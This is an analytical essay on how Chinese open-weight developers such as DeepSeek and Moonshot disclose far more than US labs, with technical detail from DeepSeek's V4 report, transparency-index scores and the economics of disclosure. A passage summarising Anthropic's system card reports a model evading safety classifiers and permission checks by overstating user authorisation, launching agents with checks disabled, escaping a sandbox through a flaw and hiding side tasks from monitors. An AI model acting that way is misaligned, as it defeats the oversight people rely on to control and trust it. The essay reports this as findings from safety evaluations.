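# Chinese Open-Weight Technical Reports and US Secrecy: How Unequal Disclosure Affects Estimates of the AI Frontier

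## Open weights, closed models and the question of who is ahead

Chinese developers of large AI models disclose much more about their best work than American developers do. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and other Chinese companies have let anyone download many of their strongest language models, often with a technical report describing how they designed, trained and tested the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep them on their own servers and say little about how large they are or how they were made. Outsiders trying to work out which country leads, by how much and at what cost therefore have fairly good records for the Chinese models but must infer a lot about the American ones.

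### Weights, tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens these numbers to dials. They are called weights, or usually parameters when people count them. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, modify it and keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Willison, a programmer who logs new models on his blog, gave the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes. Running a model that large requires a lot of expensive hardware.

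An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or programming interface (API), or not at all. "Open weight" is a weaker term than "open source". *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes openness as a gradient and notes that many people reserve "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, which few developers publish. Licences also differ. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, while Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell hosted models and earn more than $20 million in twelve months to sign a separate agreement first. Willison credited Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

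The total number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Many Chinese flagship models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use a routing step to pick a few of them for each token. The parameters used for any one token are called active, and they are a small share of the total. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced in September, has 552 billion parameters and two active counts, 8 billion for the text it reads and 16 billion for the text it writes.

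Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In pretraining, the long first phase on huge amounts of text, it grows roughly in proportion to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. Someone who knows both numbers can quickly make a rough estimate of the compute, but without them has to work backwards from chips, prices or the speed of the model's replies. Reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores, takes additional compute. MiniMax put this phase at the equivalent of 20% of pretraining compute for its M4 model.

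Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. They don't need the stronger model's weights, only its answers through an ordinary API, so a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities even if the model is closed.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a held-out benchmark, the questions are private so that developers cannot train on them. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 39 benchmarks when Meinhardt and colleagues described it. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers report many of the scores themselves, and that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got different results for many leading models when it ran the tests independently.

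Two recent launches illustrate the problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Alibaba's charts, which appeared about three weeks later, listed the same model at 59.6, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Different test settings could easily explain the gap of nearly seven points, but in Moonshot's chart less than one point separates Opus 5.5 from Kimi.

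### How the two habits formed

Neither country began with a fixed policy. In late 2022 the United States restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In March 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's test results in a technical report but withheld the model's size, training data and compute. Open weights were something of an American speciality at the time. Meta popularised them in 2023 with its Llama models, and many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount.

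DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025, both with weights and detailed papers. R1 shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, but it released R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba, which had been working on its Qwen models long before R1, adopted looser licence terms in 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

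By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models but, as Scientific American points out, offer their most capable systems only through services they control.

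### The flagships of 2026

The pattern held for most of 2026, though with more Chinese exceptions than before. Willison recorded many of the Chinese releases below as they appeared. The American models marked "by" were available on the date given, but some had come out earlier.

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | Open |
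| By 24 April | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI; Anthropic; Google | Closed |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open from 16 June |
| By 16 July | GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI; Anthropic | Closed |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open from 27 July |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Open |
| 10 September | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Open |
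| By 23 October | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5; Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI; Anthropic; Google | Closed |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open by 5 November |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed |
| By mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| 3 December | MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | Closed at launch, release planned |

Z.ai also has a successor to GLM-5.2, called GLM-5.3, which was in outside hands by 29 September, when Willison quoted Anthropic's tests of it.

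Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, decided to open Qwen3.8-Max, and then withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) dates the Qwen3.8-Max launch to August. Alibaba did release the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). DeepSeek's September release is a "Flash" model, the smallest in its new family, but the company reported better results for it than for V4-Pro and began sending V4-Pro customers to it until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready.

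MiniMax's M4 is the newest of these models. The company describes it as the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. Calling it open-source is a little early, because MiniMax planned to publish the weights some weeks after launch, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

### The apparent paradox

Most observers think the American companies are ahead. Even Moonshot's own tests, as Scientific American summarised them, put Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5. Yet the Chinese companies publish their weights and explain their methods, which the American companies keep secret.

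This difference in disclosure may be ordinary commercial sense, since a leader has secrets worth protecting and a challenger needs users. It is also possible that American secrecy makes a modest lead look large, or hides a very large one, and that Chinese developers publish only what they can give away without weakening their position.

Unequal disclosure makes even simple comparisons difficult. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score. Willison presumed that Luna is far bigger, but its size is not public. If he is right, Alibaba achieved the same measured ability with a much smaller model, but it has no such advantage if Luna is small too.

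### Public and internal frontiers

"The frontier" is also ambiguous, which causes some disagreements about who is ahead. A country's public frontier is the most capable model that its developers have made generally available at a given date, including models with closed weights such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its internal frontier is the most capable model that its developers have at that date, released or not. The internal frontier can never be below the public frontier, because developers have to build a model before they can release it.

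Part of the gap between the two is release lag, the time from a model's first working use inside its developer to its general release. The rest comes from any withheld tier, models that a developer keeps for internal or restricted use and that are clearly stronger than anything it has released.

Suppose American developers release a model of some given ability *g* months before Chinese developers release its equal. Suppose also that the American model had been working inside its developer for *a* months before release, and the Chinese one for *c* months. The Americans then reached that ability internally

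*g* + *a* − *c*

months before the Chinese did. With made-up numbers, a public gap of six months, an American lag of four and a Chinese lag of one give an internal gap of nine months. Swap the two lags and the internal gap is three. The public gap equals the internal one only if both sides wait equally long, and outsiders rarely know how long either side waits. For a withheld tier the formula doesn't work at all, because a model without a release date has no known lag.

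Published comparisons nearly always measure *g*, or something close to it. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months, but it named GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which were on the market. GPT-5.5 was also on the market, and it appears in the price table that Willison published the same day. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cited an Artificial Analysis ranking that placed Kimi second only to Claude Opus 5.5. That ranking also compared models that customers could already use. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) concluded in July that America's lead "in advanced AI" was shrinking by the month. The rankings it cited cover released models, so they support that conclusion for the public frontier but don't show whether the internal gap was shrinking, steady or growing.

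There are exceptions, but they depend on access that few people have. In the tests Willison quoted, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program's execution in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally, did so in 6%. Anthropic could run that comparison because it owns the restricted model. Restricted access doesn't always mean a stronger model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all customers, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

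The best Chinese model available to download may also differ from the best one available to use. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, and waited about as long with K3.1 Pro, whose weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the time TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Qwen4-Max has been on sale since November without published weights. Comparing open and closed models is therefore not the same as comparing China and the United States. The Epoch chart that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce colours open models by country but draws every closed model in grey, so readers would be unable to distinguish a closed Chinese flagship from the American models.

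DeepSeek may add to this confusion. In a risk policy of 3 December 2026, it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but required separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will publish the weights of models in the highest of its three risk tiers only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. DeepSeek could therefore offer its best model to all its customers without ever publishing the weights.

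## What the two sides' documents disclose

In 2026 DeepSeek and Anthropic each published a long document about a flagship model. The two documents barely overlap, and the companies differ more in what they disclose than in how much. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a 58-page technical report, explains how the company designed and trained V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about one describes training. Nearly all the others cover the models' tested abilities, risks and safeguards, which are the usual subjects of a system card.

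In the table, "not given" means the item is absent from the main text of DeepSeek's report or the training section of Anthropic's card.

| Item | DeepSeek-V4 report | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | Pro: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active; Flash: 284 billion, 13 billion active | Not given |
| Architecture | Full description, with equations, layer counts and settings | Not given |
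| Optimiser | Muon for most weights, with settings | Not given |
| Training tokens | Pro: 33 trillion; Flash: 32 trillion | Not given |
| Data sources | Broad categories | Broad categories, name of web crawler, cutoff date |
| Training hardware | Not given | Not given |
| Training cost | Not given | Not given |
| Post-training method | Specialist models for each domain, merged into one | A sentence on the values that Anthropic wants the model to have |
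| Failed attempts | A first remedy for unstable training that did not last | Not given |
| Safety tests | None | Weapons, hacking, misuse, deception and more |
| Outside testing | None | Several testers, with some findings |
| Internal use | Staff survey and a 30-task coding test | Monitoring of the model's behaviour; estimates of its effect on research speed |

Anthropic routinely withholds the size and design of its models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for the previous versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) titled his notes on the opening part of the version 5.2 card "The Usual Model Training Summary".

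### Three techniques a competitor could reuse

DeepSeek's report mostly gives enough detail for an engineer at another company to implement its attention design, its optimiser and its handling of unstable training.

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each new token to earlier ones. An ordinary model stores an entry for every earlier token and reads all of them for each new one, so the memory it uses and the computation per token both grow with the length of the text, and become very large at a million tokens. DeepSeek reduces both by merging the stored entries before the model reads them.

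Most of V4's layers alternate between two designs. In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model makes one merged entry for every four tokens, using a weighted average whose weights it learns. A small scoring network, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, then rates the merged entries against the current token. The score of merged entry *s* for token *t* is

*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σₕ *w*(*t*, *h*) · ReLU( *q*(*t*, *h*) · *k*(*s*) )

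Here *q* and *k* are short vectors that the network computes from the token and the merged entry. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the sum runs over 64 parallel scorers, each with its own weight *w*. V4-Pro attends only to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. In the other design, Heavily Compressed Attention, one entry stands for 128 tokens and the model attends to every entry. Both designs also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged, because recent words usually matter most.

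For a text of a million tokens, an ordinary layer would attend to a million entries. A Compressed Sparse layer in V4-Pro holds about 250,000 merged entries and attends to 1,024 of them, while a Heavily Compressed layer holds about 7,800 and attends to them all. The indexer still scores all 250,000, but it uses 4-bit numbers to reduce the computation for each score. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored entries that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

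DeepSeek discloses nearly everything a competitor would need to rebuild its sparse-attention design. It gives the vector sizes and the number of layers, and links to working code for details that the text leaves vague. It also explains how to introduce the design during training. V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention once the training texts had grown to 64,000 tokens, after a short stage to warm up the indexer. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek says only that the full-attention stage lasted longer, so a competitor building at that scale would have to find the right length by experiment.

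The second technique, Muon, is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual optimiser, sets the size of the change separately for each weight, while Muon computes the change for a whole matrix of weights together. A raw update matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and very weak in others, and Muon evens out these strengths. Any update matrix can be written as *UΣVᵀ*, where the singular values in *Σ* measure the strength in each direction. Muon aims for *UVᵀ*, in which every strength is 1.

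Calculating *UVᵀ* exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek approximates it by applying the same cheap formula ten times:

*M* ← *aM* + *b*(*MMᵀ*)*M* + *c*(*MMᵀ*)²*M*

Each round turns a singular value *s* into *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. For the first eight rounds, DeepSeek sets *a*, *b* and *c* to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. These values more than triple a very small *s* each round, but they don't hold *s* at 1, since an *s* of exactly 1 would drop to 0.70. For the last two rounds, DeepSeek uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which keep 1 at 1 and pull nearby values towards it, so that 0.70 becomes 0.97 and then almost exactly 1. DeepSeek also gives the momentum (0.95), the weight decay (0.1), the learning rates and a list of the parts of the model that still use AdamW, so an engineer could implement the method more or less directly from what it published.

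Third, DeepSeek describes what went wrong during training. Large mixture-of-experts models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin an expensive training run. DeepSeek first tried rolling back to an earlier saved state, but this helped only temporarily. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and found that routing, the choice of experts for each token, seemed to make those values more extreme.

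DeepSeek describes two fixes. In the first, which it calls Anticipatory Routing, the model processes the data at step *t* with its current weights but chooses the experts with weights from some steps earlier, which breaks the feedback between the two. This makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek's software switches it on only after a spike and later switches it off. In the second, cruder fix, DeepSeek limits the two internal signals that each expert multiplies together, keeping one between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. The company admits that it doesn't properly understand why either fix works. It also doesn't disclose how many steps old the routing weights should be or how long Anticipatory Routing should stay on, both of which a competitor would want to know.

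Developers do copy each other in this way. For V4, DeepSeek credits the limits on the expert signals to a 2025 OpenAI publication, and it took part of its Muon recipe from a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot.

DeepSeek is also fairly open about post-training. It trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student model, using answers the student wrote itself, to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists gave to each possible next token. Earlier developers had usually compared probabilities only for the token the student chose. DeepSeek found this too noisy and explains how it managed memory to compare them across the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

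The report can save a competitor a lot of research, and it gives outsiders an unusually good idea of where V4's efficiency comes from. It isn't enough to reproduce V4, because that would also take the training data.

### Risks and use in Anthropic's card

Anthropic is about as open about the Claude model's dangers as DeepSeek is about V4's design. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

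Some of the findings are unflattering, and a company that wanted only to advertise would have left them out. The model gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

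The card also describes use inside the company, which outsiders can rarely learn about any other way. In rare cases, while working for Anthropic's staff, the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even more rarely, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The company also estimated how much the model speeds up its AI research, and concluded that the effect was in line with existing trends and that the model remained well below the level of its human researchers.

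Outside organizations did part of the testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported findings consistent with Anthropic's view of the research risk. Another partner saw the model read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. But Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card.

DeepSeek's evidence on internal use is thinner. It surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers, all of whom already used V4-Pro for coding, on whether the model was ready to be their main coding tool. 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Employees are hardly neutral about their own company's model, although they did complain of trivial mistakes and of V4-Pro misreading vague requests. DeepSeek also collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 as a test. V4-Pro passed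 67% of the 30, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5 at 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%.

V4's report has no safety results. DeepSeek may still have run safety tests, but outsiders who want results have to run their own, which they can do because they have the weights. They can't fill in Anthropic's omissions the same way. For example, the company reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task, but outsiders can't tell, even by testing through an API, whether the saving came from a smaller model, a better design or shorter answers.

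### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two documents can't show whether these habits are typical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. The index assesses one flagship model per company, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

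The mean score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, followed by two smaller enterprise developers, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Then came Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, Amazon with 39 and OpenAI with 35, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The two Chinese companies averaged 29. They differed on only 12 indicators, of which DeepSeek satisfied nine and Alibaba three, so DeepSeek's total was 32 and Alibaba's 26. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which the team calls three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. (Other passages of the paper put that average at 25.3 and Anthropic at 43, but the higher figures fit the overall mean.)

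Two companies that release their weights scored below four large American companies that keep theirs secret. The results by topic explain much of this difference. The table gives the percentage of indicators each company satisfied in ten of the larger groups.

| Topic (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mean of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 17 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 31 |
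| Data properties (5) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Compute (9) | 44 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 26 |
| Model information (4) | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Capabilities (4) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Risks (5) | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 32 |
| Model mitigations (5) | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 37 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 43 |
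| Safeguards for downstream users (5) | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

In the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba each satisfied three of the four indicators on basic facts about the model, while Google and OpenAI satisfied none. Anthropic and OpenAI scored far higher than both Chinese companies on risks, safeguards and monitoring. The V4 report and the Claude card show the same division a year later.

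The total depends heavily on how many indicators each topic gets. Of the 100 indicators, 20 cover data and 36 cover what happens after release, but only four cover information about the model, and publishing the weights is worth one point. DeepSeek would get the same credit for explaining its attention design in a paragraph as in ten pages of equations. This scoring is reasonable for informing customers, regulators and the public, which is roughly what Wan and colleagues want to do. But the total is nearly useless for estimating how V4 works or what it took to train, and the row for model information is much more helpful.

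How the team gathered information may also have mattered. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta were among seven companies that prepared their own reports for the index, which let them disclose new facts. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic didn't, so the team filled in their entries from public information. All 13 companies could then respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points. Wan and colleagues found that companies that participated more scored considerably higher. They concede that some indicators rest on Western ideas of oversight and that English searches may have missed some Chinese material, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching.

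This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also left the work to the team and still outscored every large developer that submitted a report, except IBM. OpenAI submitted one and finished only three points above DeepSeek. I put more weight on the contrast between topics, which is much too large to be explained by a few missed web pages.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

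DeepSeek also seems to be disclosing less about compute. For R1 it earned four of the nine compute points, for disclosing the type and amount of hardware, the length of the final training run, who owned the computers and how it divided them among its teams. The main text of the V4 report gives neither the number of chips nor the training time. DeepSeek may be disclosing more about safety. Its December 2026 risk policy has three risk tiers, and such a document could have earned it points for risk thresholds, where it had none in 2025.

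### Training data

Neither side discloses much about its training data. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, and says it filtered out mass-produced web text. It doesn't name its datasets or give each category's share. Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, without naming those models. It adds that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows website owners' instructions and that the model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026.

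The main difference is that DeepSeek discloses how many tokens it trained on, while Anthropic does not. That number matters a great deal for estimating training compute, but it doesn't measure the quality of the data. DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's lead over the larger V3.2 on most tests to a combination of better architecture, data and training. Without the data, outsiders can't work out how much each contributed.

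Secrecy about data is common well beyond these two companies. Eight of the 13 companies in the index earned no points for data properties. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but IBM satisfied every data indicator, so a company can evidently disclose this information if it wants to. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so it is unclear how many of the test questions each model had already seen.

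## Why Chinese developers publish and US leaders do not

Economists have a standard argument for why companies should disclose nearly everything about their products, and American AI developers seem to defy it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted them and can't lie about the number, because anyone can count them after the sale. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, since one with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's claim, so the seller does best to state the true number. In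 *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman whose customers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather disclose too. The silent average then falls to 2.45, more students disclose, and this continues until no student gains by staying silent.

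### When silence is not bad news

Taken literally, the argument would mean that OpenAI hides the size of GPT-5.6 Luna because the number is embarrassing. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free. A 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, which Smith sets out, adds a fixed cost *c*. A seller of quality *x* then discloses only if *x* is at least some threshold *T*, where

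*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

The left-hand side is what a seller at the threshold keeps after paying to disclose. The right-hand side is the average quality of silent sellers, which is also what buyers will pay them. Suppose each apple is worth $1 and a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. Silent sellers then have *T*/2 apples on average, so *T* = 2*c*. If a label costs $10, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box. If it costs $30, the threshold rises to 60, so even some sellers with better-than-average boxes stay silent. At $50 or more, no one labels their boxes.

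In this model, a silent seller's box may not be empty, but the sellers with the fullest boxes are still the first to disclose. In AI, by contrast, the leaders say the least about how they build their models. Smith notes that critics often ask why disclosure should cost every company the same. If good news costs more to disclose than mediocre news, the strongest companies may stay silent along with the weakest. Smith cites a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer in which a competitor or some other party is more likely to harm a company after good news. In some of its equilibria, only companies with moderately good news disclose, so outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a company is very weak or very strong.

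Smith also distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. Companies have good reason to disclose a technical advance that makes rivals give up, but they tend to hide information that rivals could use. Competitors can see from a benchmark score how far behind they are, but a training recipe does more to help them catch up. Anthropic's system card roughly follows this division. Customers can also judge a model by using it, so they have little reason to punish a developer for hiding its parameter count. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, even a high-quality company may stay silent when disclosure is free.

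### A leader and a follower

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights and methods. The numbers below are made up and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the model stays closed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Revenue lost by publishing (30%) | −300 | −30 |
| Value of extra users, recruits and reputation | +50 | +50 |
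| Net effect of publishing | −250 | +20 |

Both developers lose the same share of their revenue and receive the same benefit, but the leader has ten times as much revenue to lose. If publishing costs a share *s* of revenue *R* and brings a benefit *B*, it pays when

*R* < *B* / *s*

which here means revenue below about $167 million. A leader that everybody already knows probably gets less than 50 from the extra attention, which would make publishing even less attractive. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a starker version of the same trade-off. There, a developer that opens its model gives up its share of the revenue entirely and receives only a reputational gain, equal to the model's performance multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

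The calculation applies to each model separately. If the leader also has a small or ageing model that earns $20 million, it loses only $6 million by publishing that model, which is less than it gains.

Whether a developer publishes also depends on what its competitors do. A follower earning $250 million from a closed model would keep it closed if publishing would lose it $75 million. If a rival then publishes an equally good model and the follower's revenue drops to $100 million, publishing becomes worthwhile. This may partly explain why so many Chinese developers publish.

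Share prices provide some support for this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around the launches of R1 and Kimi K3. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot launched K3 and promised its weights, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%. Futures tied to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%. Taboga doesn't treat these falls as effects of the launch, because chip stocks were already falling, a war was escalating and the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. Still, investors seem to have thought K3 threatened other Chinese challengers more than the American leaders.

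### The comparison with military secrets

Governments face a similar choice with secret weapons. If they reveal a weapon, they may impress rivals and allies, but the enemy can start working on a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that revealing can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability that isn't unique and that the adversary would struggle to counter. Their evidence comes from a long case study of American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

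Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can disclose selectively, for example by convincing others that its missiles hit ships at a certain range while hiding the technical data. American AI developers do much the same when they publish test results but keep the training method secret. Green and Long's two conditions also seem to make sense for companies. A developer loses little by publishing a technique its competitors already have, but a lot by publishing one they could copy within months.

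The analogy fails in other ways. A navy can benefit from a secret submarine detector for decades, but a company has to sell access to its model to earn money from it directly. Selling access shows competitors what the model can do and lets them collect its answers for distillation. A countermeasure can also make a weapon useless, whereas a copied model works as well as before and only its price falls. Unlike a state whose enemy copies its weapons, an AI developer may well gain when strangers copy its model, because they find faults, write software for it and train others to use it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models published on Hugging Face by August 2026.

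### What Chinese developers gain

According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, Chinese developers started publishing because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, and not because they believed in openness. The newsletter's author, who has visited several of them, writes that most want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

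A little-known company that offers only a chat website may be reselling someone else's model. Weights are the kind of checkable disclosure that Grossman's argument depends on, since anyone can run them and measure their size and speed. But they can't show what the training cost or whether the developer used a competitor's outputs. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's low costs for R1 were mostly self-reported and that later analyses questioned them. Proof of authorship matters less to a company such as Alibaba, which customers already know.

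Publishing weights also helps developers who are short of chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after launching K3 because it couldn't serve them all. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison, at about 33 tokens a second. Once the weights are public, cloud companies abroad can run the model on their own chips, and businesses can use it without sending data to China. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models. This ranking is good evidence that the models are widely used, but income is hard to infer from it, because people buy cheap models in bulk and a developer may earn nothing when another company hosts its model.

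These companies may also have less revenue at home to protect. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

Recruitment is another motive. In *Eight Days in China*, White (2026) described visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and other developers in April 2026. White isn't a neutral observer, because he works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but he did speak to staff directly. He found that the developers treat openness as the default and use it to recruit, build credibility and take part in international research. The researchers he met were about 25 on average and earned much less than star researchers at American companies. Published work probably matters a lot to people at that stage of their careers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source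 AI* (2025), which draws on interviews from 14 open language model projects, also lists career advancement among contributors' motives.

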